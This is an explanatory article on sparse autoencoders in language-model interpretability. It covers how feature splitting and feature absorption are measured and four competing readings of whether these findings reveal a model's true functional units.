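# Feature splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders as evidence about discrete functional units

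## Sparse autoencoders and the idea of a discrete functional unit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into separate and, they hope, meaningful parts. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its inner workings. Researchers have used SAEs to find parts that correspond to recognisable subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or security flaws in computer code.

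The number and breadth of the features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds depend partly on settings the researcher chooses. Larger SAEs tend to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones (feature splitting), and a general feature sometimes fails to activate where a more specific one represents its content (feature absorption). One can take these findings as evidence that language models have no parts of a fixed size, or only as evidence about SAEs. Which interpretation is right matters to anyone who hopes to sort a model's internal states into kinds, such as beliefs, judgements and evaluations.

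### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A list of $d$ activations is a vector, or point, in a space of $d$ dimensions. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which many SAEs take as input.

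A single number, or neuron, usually doesn't stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual alternative is that a property corresponds to a direction in activation space, which may involve many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) split this idea into two claims in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Decomposability means that activations can be described in terms of features that are each understandable on their own. Linearity, also called the linear representation hypothesis, means that each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$, so that an activation vector is roughly a sum, $x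 \approx \sum_i a_i w_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on that input.

Researchers often test for a direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a labelled property. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Probes for black against white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only the colours might well have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

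The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that all of a model's features are directions, and the weak version is that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as work listed by Lee and colleagues in which the days of the week lie on a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false for transformers. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute. SAE research mostly takes linearity as a working assumption, which affects everything built on that assumption because an SAE returns a list of directions whether or not the model's own representations are directions.

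### More features than dimensions

If features are directions, the leading explanation for why neurons respond to such odd mixtures is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it stored four features in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

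The drawback is interference. The directions are no longer at right angles, so one active feature looks like a faint trace of others. In high dimensions this interference is small, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved a version of this. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, then on the order of $k^2 \log m$ neurons are enough to store all of them and recover each with a linear probe. Their proof also distinguishes the vector that a feature adds to the activations from the vector that a probe uses to detect it. These are easy to confuse, but they can point in different directions.

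Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, because polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each with a different correct next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition.

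### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo the packing. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers and computes a code $f$ with $m$ numbers, where $m$ is usually much larger than $d$. Its decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the activation:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

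Training sets the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$. In the simplest case, the function $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the $m$ entries of the code is called a latent. Each latent has one row of the encoder, which determines when it fires, and one column of the decoder, called its decoder direction. The latent adds this direction to the reconstruction in proportion to its activity. The number of latents, $m$, is called the dictionary size, or width.

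In its classic form, training minimises the average of this loss over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Researchers want a code with few non-zero entries, and the average number of non-zero entries is called the L0. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, can't minimize this count directly because the count changes only in jumps and has no slope to follow. The penalty instead uses the L1 norm, $\|f\|_1$, which is the sum of the entries' absolute values and does have a slope.

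The L1 penalty is an imperfect substitute for counting nonzero latents because it pushes every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. Training could also lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking the code and lengthening the decoder directions to match, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one. Later designs include TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest entries of the code, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent and set values below it to zero.

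Widths range from hundreds of latents to millions. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The L0 need not grow with the width. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a series of SAEs on the small model GPT-2. The width rose from 768 to 98,304 across the series, while the L0 stayed between 35 and 44.

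As an example, take the three colours that Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) store in a plane in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Red has the direction $(1, 0)$, green $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$. Suppose an SAE has these three vectors as its decoder directions and its encoder rows, with no constants and $\lambda = 0.1$. Given the activation $(1/3, 0)$, the encoder computes $1/3$, $-1/6$ and $-1/6$, and the ReLU leaves the code $(1/3, 0, 0)$, which represents a dark red. The decoder returns $(1/3, 0)$, so the error is zero, one latent is active, and the loss is $0.1 \times 1/3$, or about 0.03.

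Red at 1, green at 2/3 and blue at 2/3, which together make a salmon colour, also add up to exactly $(1/3, 0)$. This code reconstructs the activation as well as dark red does, but its loss is $0.1 \times 7/3$, or about 0.23. Dark red is the better answer only because of the penalty. If the model had combined three colours, the SAE's code would still contain only one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the code becomes unique if no more than two colours can occur together, so recovery depends on an assumption about how the model uses its features.

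The encoder can also cause errors when the dictionary is good. Red and green at full strength give the activation $(1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$. The encoder computes only $1/2$ for each, because the green direction points partly away from the red one, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case but make the previous reconstruction wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists this gap between what one shared encoder computes and the best sparse code for each input as a source of failure distinct from a poor dictionary.

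### Latents, features and functional units

A latent is a unit of the SAE, while a feature is a property that the model itself represents. A latent may capture a feature, part of one, or nothing that the model uses. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, and the terms "feature splitting" and "feature absorption" actually describe what happens to latents.

Features are harder to define. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. If any function of the input is a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If a feature has to be something that people understand, the definition leaves out anything a model has discovered that people have not. They settle loosely on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and concede that this is slightly circular. This definition also doesn't settle how specific a feature should be, since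 a large network might dedicate a neuron to cats and a larger one might have separate neurons for Siamese and Persian cats. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

A discrete functional unit is a separable internal state with its own causal role, which can be present or absent while the others stay unchanged. This is a stricter standard than being a direction that a probe can find, because a probe shows that information is available in the activations but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers intervene, most simply by ablation, removing a component's contribution and observing how the output changes. Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether removing a latent removes its concept from the model's responses, whether activating it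 alone is enough to produce the matching behaviour, and whether its effect stays within that concept.

None of these checks is conclusive. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that when a model has redundant pathways, ablation can make a state it uses look dispensable. The opposite error also occurs when an edit changes the answer through a pathway that was inactive before the intervention.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is unique if no equally good set divides the same activity differently, complete if it includes everything needed for the model's computation, and atomic if its units do not break down into smaller ones. They are unsure whether such a set exists.

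A model could have discrete functional units and still lack a canonical set. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, draw a comparison with biology, where a neuron's firing is a simple activity at one level and the product of ion channels opening and closing at the level below. Biologists still regard neurons as real parts of the brain. Similarly, finding that a unit has smaller parts is evidence that it isn't atomic, but by itself is little evidence about whether it has a causal role.

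### What sorting by kind requires

Suppose someone wants to classify each of a model's listed features as belief-like (it represents how things are), judgement-like (it is a verdict on the case at hand) or evaluative (it ranks options as better or worse). All three requirements matter here. If two equally good lists divide the same activity differently, a statement such as "a fifth of the features are evaluative" is true of one list and false of the other. If the list is incomplete, a kind of feature that seems absent from the model may only be missing from the list. And if a single entry combines "this request asks for malware" with "refusing is better", it belongs in two categories.

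Another difficulty is that a state's topic does not determine its kind. Williams and colleagues point out that believing a house is on fire is quite different from intending to set it on fire, although the content is the same. Whether a state is labeled a belief or an intention depends on what it does in the system, and one can only ask what it does after picking it out from its surroundings.

Still, sorting a model's internal states into kinds may not require fully canonical units. If every part of a belief-like state were itself belief-like, a finer dictionary would change the number of units but not their classification. The sorting would fail if a state's kind changed with the granularity of the dictionary. Which of these holds is an empirical matter that depends on two easily confused questions: whether the model's internal states come in units of a fixed granularity, and whether the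 results of training SAEs could show if they do.

There is reason to doubt that an SAE's latents recover the model's true structure, even before looking at any particular result. The training loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, and Lamsiyah and colleagues treat recovery of that structure as a separate question that needs its own test. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every point in the space, but would contain no structure.

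It is also hard to tell whether an SAE has learned a good dictionary. Gao and colleagues checked whether their SAEs had latents for 61 labelled properties that one might expect a model to represent, but they acknowledge that this test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Latents can be compared directly with the true features only in artificial data, where the experimenter knows what those features are. Lamsiyah and colleagues report one such experiment with 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 latents active per input and 23.4% with 50, although the features were equally discrete in both runs.

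So the two questions can have different answers. An SAE might split its latents even if the model's units are fixed. Several SAEs might also learn the same latents from a model that has no fixed units, if they share a bias from training.

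## What was found: feature splitting and feature absorption

Bricken and colleagues gave the first detailed account of feature splitting. They trained a series of SAEs on the same layer of a one-layer language model, keeping the sparsity penalty fixed and increasing the number of latents. A kind of text that had one latent in a dictionary of 512 often had several narrower ones in dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384. About a year later, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024; NeurIPS 2025). They found latents that seemed to track a simple property but did not fire on some obvious cases of it.

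### How latents split

The clearest example of splitting involves base64, a way of writing any data with 64 ordinary characters, which produces strings that look like random letters and digits. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for these strings, which seemed to fire on every token in them. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered the same tokens, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more.

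One of the three latents fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. They had nearly the same effect on the model's output, except that the digit latent promoted digits as the next token much less. Bricken and colleagues think this comes from the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. It merges neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit never directly follows a single-digit token. The model can use this regularity to predict slightly better, even in an otherwise random string.

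The remaining latent followed no obvious rule. Its strong response to the string ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces, provided a clue. Bricken and colleagues decoded the passages that activated each latent most and found readable text only for this one. Nobody had been looking for a difference between base64 strings that encode text and those that encode something else.

Latents for mathematical writing split in a similar way. The smallest SAE had three latents for technical prose, one of which fired mainly on the word "the" and made general mathematical words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The SAE with 16,384 latents had separate versions of this latent for different fields. The machine learning version raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", the abstract algebra version raised that of "quotient" and "subgroup", and the version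 for gravitation and field theory raised that of "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". In one of the larger SAEs, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to "the", each in a different context.

These narrower latents differ in their effects as well as in the text that activates them, so it is hard to dismiss them as arbitrary slices of a broader latent. An SAE is trained only on the model's activations, not on how the model later uses them. If a latent that fires in algebra texts also makes algebra words more likely, that match is evidence from outside the training objective that the latent is not arbitrary.

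In another case, the broad latent looks like the artefact. Bricken and colleagues found that small dictionaries contained many latents that each fired on every instance of a single token, such as the letter P at the start of a word. It would be odd for the model to compute this in the layer they studied, because it could get the same effect more simply by learning which tokens tend to follow P. Larger dictionaries contained many P latents, which fired in different contexts and had different effects on the output. The researchers' explanation is that the model never had a general P feature in that layer, and the small SAE had combined several narrower ones.

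Bricken and colleagues found that latents at one dictionary size could both split and merge to form the latents at the next, so successive dictionaries did not form a simple tree in which each broad latent branches into narrower ones. They traced this by linking latents from different dictionaries that had similar activity. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations over the tokens on which one latent fired, did the same for the tokens on which the other fired, and kept the larger value. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and 0 for two lists at right angles.) They drew a link where the value exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the graph readable.

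Two latents can be linked in this way without having related meanings. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related criterion, which treats one latent as the parent of another if it nearly always fires when the other does. In one of their SAEs, a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", counted as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those words, for no apparent reason. Another supposed parent fired on a fifth of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning. Cosine similarity ignores the overall strength of activity, so Bricken and colleagues' measure may have the same weakness, and some of the merges in their graph could be spurious. The base64 splits are better supported because Bricken and colleagues also examined those latents individually.

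The number of latents an SAE has for something is also a poor guide to how much it matters to the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites an example from Braun and colleagues (2024). An ordinary SAE had 593 latents for the single direction along which the activations varied most, even though interfering with that direction after the first token of a text made no difference to the model's behaviour. An SAE trained with a different, "end-to-end" objective had only two latents for the same direction.

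### A latent that misses "short"

Bricken and colleagues had already noticed gaps in some of their latents. In a random sample of text, their main latent for Arabic script did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"). Another latent for Arabic script fired in exactly those places. They reported that a second latent's activity often explains such gaps, but did not study the pattern systematically.

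This requires a property with clear right answers, so Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their prompts gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word for the model to complete. The model does well on this task. It must have learned how the words are spelled, because each one is a single token, which it receives whole rather than letter by letter.

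For each letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the position of the word. They then searched each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma models, for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one or two latents stood out. They used the F1 score to measure how well these latents detected the letter. The score combines precision (the share of words a latent fires on that start with the letter) and recall (the share of words starting with the letter that the latent fires on), and a perfect detector scores 1.

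No SAE's latents did as well as the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall, so they were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with a high L0, they tended to have low precision and high recall.

The main example comes from an SAE on layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Instead, latent 1085 fires, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT".

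Latent 1085, the latent for "short", also adds the S direction to the reconstruction, which suggests that latent 6510 is not simply a poor S latent next to an unrelated one. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 presumably is on the words where it fires, so the two differences cancel out. If latent 6510 has a similarity of 0.6 and an activity of 1, it adds 0.6 units of the S direction, and latent 1085 adds $5 \times 0.12 = 0.6$ units.

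Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model used this component. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in the logit of S, the right answer, minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. A logit is the score from which the model computes a token's probability. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the SAE didn't itself alter the output. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered the difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by well below 0.5.

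This result leaves open which part of latent 1085 matters. The model might get the spelling from the identity of the word, which would make the latent's small S component incidental. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from latent 1085 by projection and repeated the ablation with the remainder, which had no significant effect. At least for the word "short", then, the model's answer depended on the same direction that marks other words starting with S, and the SAE's description of the model was incomplete because its latent for that direction was off.

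Chanin and colleagues say that latent 1085 has absorbed the S feature. They attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which is lower for one active latent than for two, and they support the explanation with a toy model and a proof.

### Counting splits and absorbed cases

A letter can be split between latents without absorption. In an SAE on layer 0 with an L0 of 105, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for the letter L, one for words that start with a lower-case "l" and one for words that start with a capital. The split follows a clear rule, and a researcher who wants the general category can count a word as an L word if either latent fires. For some purposes, two latents may be more useful than one.

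Chanin and colleagues detect feature splitting with a $k$-sparse probe, a linear probe that can use only $k$ latents. To select the latents, they first train a probe on all of them with an L1 penalty and keep the $k$ with the largest weights. They then increase $k$ by one at a time and measure the F1 score. For the letter L, going from one latent to two raised the score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, no additional latent added as much as 0.01. They count a new latent as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03, a threshold they picked by inspection, though they say any value between 0.01 and 0.05 works well. By this measure, splitting is more common in sparser SAEs.

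A latent for the single word "short" can't produce such a jump, because it accounts for only one of the many words that start with S. The test therefore counts a latent as part of a split only if it covers a sizeable share of the category. This makes the difference between splitting and absorption partly one of degree, which fits Chanin and colleagues' description of absorption as a problematic form of splitting.

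The practical difference is still large. To repair the S latent, a researcher would have to add latent 1085 for "short" and find the corresponding latent for every other word that latent 6510 misses. Nothing about latent 6510 indicates which words these are. The examples that activate it most strongly all start with S, so someone inspecting them would probably conclude that it detects S words in general. Chanin and colleagues found the gaps by comparing it with a probe, which requires labelled examples of the property. For properties such as deceptive behaviour, where a missed case could be serious, good labels are much harder to get than for spelling.

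To find out how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues automated the analysis of "short". For each letter and each SAE, the procedure is as follows:

1. Find the main latents for the letter with a $k$-sparse probe, including any that result from a split.
2. Collect the words that the ordinary linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
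3. For each of these words, estimate how much the ablation of each active latent would lower the model's preference for the right letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect is larger than the next latent's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. The thresholds again come from inspecting the data. Most absorbing latents had a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, so a minimum of 0.025 mainly excludes unrelated latents before the slow ablation step. Chanin and colleagues say any margin between 0.5 and 3.0 would work as well as 1.0.

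They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. To check whether the effect was specific to Gemma or to the JumpReLU design of its SAEs, they trained their own SAEs on the early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. These also showed absorption, both with the classic L1 penalty and, on Llama, with the TopK design. This evidence is thinner because it covers only a few SAEs.

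The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words on which a main latent still fires weakly and words for which several latents share the S direction without any one dominating. It also can't be measured in the later layers. At around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the model copies the spelling information from the word to the end of the prompt, where it will produce the answer. After that, ablating a latent at the word's position has almost no effect, whether or not absorption has occurred. Chanin and colleagues accepted these limits because they wanted to show beyond doubt that absorption exists.

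Another experiment by Chanin and colleagues provides less direct evidence for the same conclusion. They tried to change the model's answer by turning off the latent for a word's true first letter and turning on the latent for another letter at its average strength. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this worked fairly well on average, but some words switched completely and others did not change at all. Absorption would produce this pattern, because turning off the S latent has no effect on a word for which it was already off. However, they did not test whether the words that did not change were the absorbed ones. The edits also worked better with the narrower SAEs, which have less absorption.

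### A broader measure of absorption

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), including Chanin, revised the measure in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs. When they inspected SAEs by hand, they found many cases of absorption that the original rate misses. Often the main latent was weaker than it should have been but still active, or several other latents together made up the difference. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption were of these types.

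Their version replaces ablation with a calculation of how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction. Let $p$ be the probe's direction, with length one, let $d_i$ be the decoder direction of latent $i$, and let $f_i$ be its activity on a word. The latent's contribution is then $c_i = f_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$. The score applies to words that the probe classifies correctly and for which the main latents contribute less than the full amount of the direction in the model's activation. For such a word it is

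$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} c_i}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} c_i + \sum_{\text{main}} c_i}$$

A word scores zero if the probe classifies it correctly but it fails either condition. The SAE's overall score is the average over all words the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the main S latent contributes 6 units on some word and two other latents contribute 3 and 1. The score is $4/(4+6) = 0.4$. The original measure would count this word as not absorbed at all, because the main latent fires. For a word like "short", where the main latent contributes nothing, the score is 1. The calculation needs no prompts or ablation, so it is much faster and works at every layer.

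The drawback is that the score no longer tests whether the model uses the contribution. It is also very inclusive. The formula allows minimum thresholds and a limit on the number of absorbing latents, but Karvonen and colleagues set these so that any latent outside the main group counts if it adds anything to the probe's direction. In a space where many directions overlap slightly, some latents will do so by accident. An SAE could therefore score above zero without any absorption in the original sense, and the two measures' values aren't directly comparable. Comparisons between SAEs on the same measure are more trustworthy.

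In such comparisons, the revised score changes with width and sparsity in the same way as the original rate. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption on Gemma-2-2B got worse with width in all seven, though only slightly in the Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together. It also got worse in the Gemma Scope SAEs from 16,000 to a million latents, on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A higher L0 reduced absorption.

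Over the same range of widths, wider SAEs reconstructed the activations better, and their latents were easier to describe. Karvonen and colleagues measured ease of description by having a language model describe a latent from examples, then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. A researcher who judged SAEs by how sensible their individual latents look would therefore prefer the wide ones, even though their general latents have more gaps.

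The first-letter test also needs a model that can spell. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, the results for absorption and several other tests followed substantially different patterns. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker representation of concepts such as spelling. Both versions of the measure treat the probe's direction as the feature the SAE should have found. They can show that an SAE divides this direction among its latents, but they depend on the assumption that the model has a general feature for each letter. The best evidence for that assumption is the ablation work on words like "short", which the revised score leaves out.

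### Recent measurements

Work from 2026 mostly confirms the earlier trends. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured absorption for all 26 letters in ReLU and TopK SAEs of three widths, and the average rate again rose as the SAEs became wider and sparser. But some of the SAEs had no real absorption, so the effect can be negligible at favourable settings.

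Splitting and absorption depend on an SAE's design as well as its size. Cao and colleagues repeated the tests for both on GPT-2 small, using SAEs with about 24,000 latents and L0 values between 32 and 80. Matryoshka SAEs and their own tree-shaped SAEs did better than the TopK design on both tests at every level of sparsity. A design based on matching pursuit, which selects latents one after another, did considerably worse than TopK on both.

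Nearly all of this evidence concerns spelling. Every word has exactly one first letter, and that letter has little to do with the word's meaning, so absorption might be more or less common for a category such as "animal". *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the test to families of concepts in GPT-2 and reports two figures. Mean absorption includes partial cases, much as in SAEBench, while full absorption requires that the main latents be off and that a single other latent account for at least 40% of the probe's direction in the activation. Separating the two is useful because a latent that fires too weakly can still serve as a detector, unlike one that doesn't fire at all.

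## Four readings of the findings

Researchers mostly agree about the measurements but disagree about whether the narrow latents of a large SAE are the model's real units, combinations of simpler units, or one useful division among many. Some argue that splitting and absorption cannot settle this, because they show how SAEs work but not what the model's units are.

### The finest features are the real ones

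Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an idealised set of "true features" that an SAE would find if its dictionary had no size limit. In their account, these features often come in groups of similar ones, and the model stores each group in very tight superposition, along directions that lie close together. A small SAE has too few latents to separate the features in a group, so each latent covers roughly the whole group and is less specific than the features in it.

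Such crowding needs an explanation, because the features in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks spread out to limit interference. Bricken and colleagues suspect that in real models some features have similar directions because they have similar effects on the output. For example, a feature that fires on full stops should make tokens that begin with a space and a capital letter more likely, and several features for full stops in different contexts would all need this effect.

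A model could combine a feature for "the" with one for physics, but Bricken and colleagues argue that a dedicated feature for "the" in physics allows sharper predictions. In their one-layer model, each feature adds a certain amount to the score of each possible next token. With two separate features, the score of "Lagrangian" gets one boost because it can follow "the" and another because it is common in physics. The physics boost applies throughout the text, even where a noun can't come next. A dedicated feature can raise the score of "Lagrangian" only after "the" in physics text.

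If the conjecture is right, researchers don't have to find the exact number of features, because an SAE with too few latents still gives a usable summary. Splitting would also be welcome in many cases. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on "bank" in both financial and geographical texts and splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". (They add that splitting can also produce less useful latents, which fire on the word "bank" in any context.)

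The conjecture predates the systematic work on absorption, but it also suggests an interpretation of absorption. The latent for words that start with S would be a summary that has begun to split, and it would fail to activate on "short" because a more accurate latent has taken over there.

Bricken and colleagues do not fully commit to this picture. They concede that the L1 penalty may make SAE codes too sparse, in which case a better method might find separate features for "the" and for physics, but they expect the dedicated features to be real "to some extent". They also consider that some features may be surfaces with several dimensions, which they call feature manifolds, rather than single directions. Some such surfaces have no unique description as a finite list of directions. Latents could then keep splitting as the dictionary grew, and there might be no good answer to how many features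 the model has.

### The real features are fewer and simpler

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, interprets the same results in nearly the opposite way. Till defines a true feature as a direction that represents one reasonably clear quantity, plays a causal role in the model and is in its most atomic form, so an arbitrary mixture of two true features is not necessarily a true feature. Till argues that the sparsity penalty encourages SAEs to learn common combinations of these features instead of the features themselves.

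In a hypothetical layer with three true features, features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together in roughly fixed proportions, while feature 3 is rare. An SAE with three latents could learn one for each feature. It could instead learn one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for both together, with encoder weights that keep the single-feature latents off when both features are present. The second solution uses one fewer active latent whenever features 1 and 2 occur together, but it has no latent for feature 3.

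Whether this lowers the SAE's loss depends on how often the features occur. Suppose that the three directions are at right angles, that each feature has strength 1 when present, and that $\lambda = 0.1$. When features 1 and 2 occur together, two separate latents add a penalty of $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. A combined latent has an activity of $\sqrt{2}$ and adds a penalty of about 0.14, which is about 0.06 less. Each time feature 3 occurs without a latent, the reconstruction error rises by 1 and the penalty falls by 0.1, so the loss rises by 0.9. The combined latent therefore lowers the average loss if features 1 and 2 occur together more than about 15 times as often as feature 3 occurs.

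Till considers two remedies and doubts both. A weaker penalty would reduce the incentive but also bring back polysemantic latents. A wider dictionary would have room for feature 3, but if features 1 and 2 occur together in varying proportions, the SAE may use the extra latents for different mixtures of them. Even if the dictionary had room for every feature, researchers would still have to find the true features among many combinations.

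Till applies the argument to the many latents for "the". Suppose the model has separate features for the token "the", for mathematical prose, for topology and for abstract algebra. A narrow SAE might learn a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, because that combination is common. A wider one has room for rarer combinations, such as "the" in mathematical prose about topology. The latents become more specific, although the model's features have not changed. They also have similar directions, because they all contain the direction for "the". If the combinations together cover nearly every case of "the", the SAE no longer needs a latent for "the" itself.

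Lewis Smith (2024), in *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, gives a simpler example, which Leask and colleagues also use. A model represents coloured shapes with three features for colour (red, green and blue) and three for shape (circle, square and triangle). An SAE with six latents can have one for each feature, and it then needs two active latents for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so it needs only one active latent for a blue square. Both reconstruct every shape, but the larger SAE has half the L0. If the model also represented three sizes, there would be nine simple features and 27 combinations.

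Smith compares a catalogue of such combinations to the memory of Funes, a character in a Borges story. Funes remembers everything and gives each number its own name, and he can't understand why this is the opposite of a number system.

An SAE can lose a general category as well as an ingredient. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for punctuation that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. No latent remains for punctuation in general, even though the general category may be what affects the model's behaviour.

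Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, develop a mathematical theory of such basic units, which they call atoms. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ of $M$ possible atoms, that one can recover the atoms from the sum, and that the inputs have enough variety in their combinations of atoms. They prove that if a dictionary has fewer than $M$ entries but still describes every activation exactly, it must use at least $2K$ entries for some inputs.

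They explain the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until this person wants to mention a tree on its own, which requires a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Using separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" takes less effort overall.

Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms should still contain the most common ones, as long as its sparsity setting is suitable. A large enough dictionary should have latents for both the general and the specific features in a hierarchy, so a general latent lost to splitting should come back in a still larger SAE.

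The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Some general latents disappeared and then returned as the SAEs grew. For example, in an SAE with 512 latents, a latent for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of the examples with "ab". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24%, because a new latent for "ab" had taken over part of the "a" direction. In the largest SAEs, a latent again detected the general prefix well. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents per input as the largest ones, so they suggest that splitting may come mainly from an overly strict sparsity limit.

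Peng and colleagues combine elements of both positions. Like Bricken and colleagues, they expect larger dictionaries to come closer to the model's real features. But they count general features among the real ones and treat the loss of a general latent as a temporary error.

### No granularity is privileged

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features. They advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task, such as detecting a property, removing knowledge from a model or steering its behaviour.

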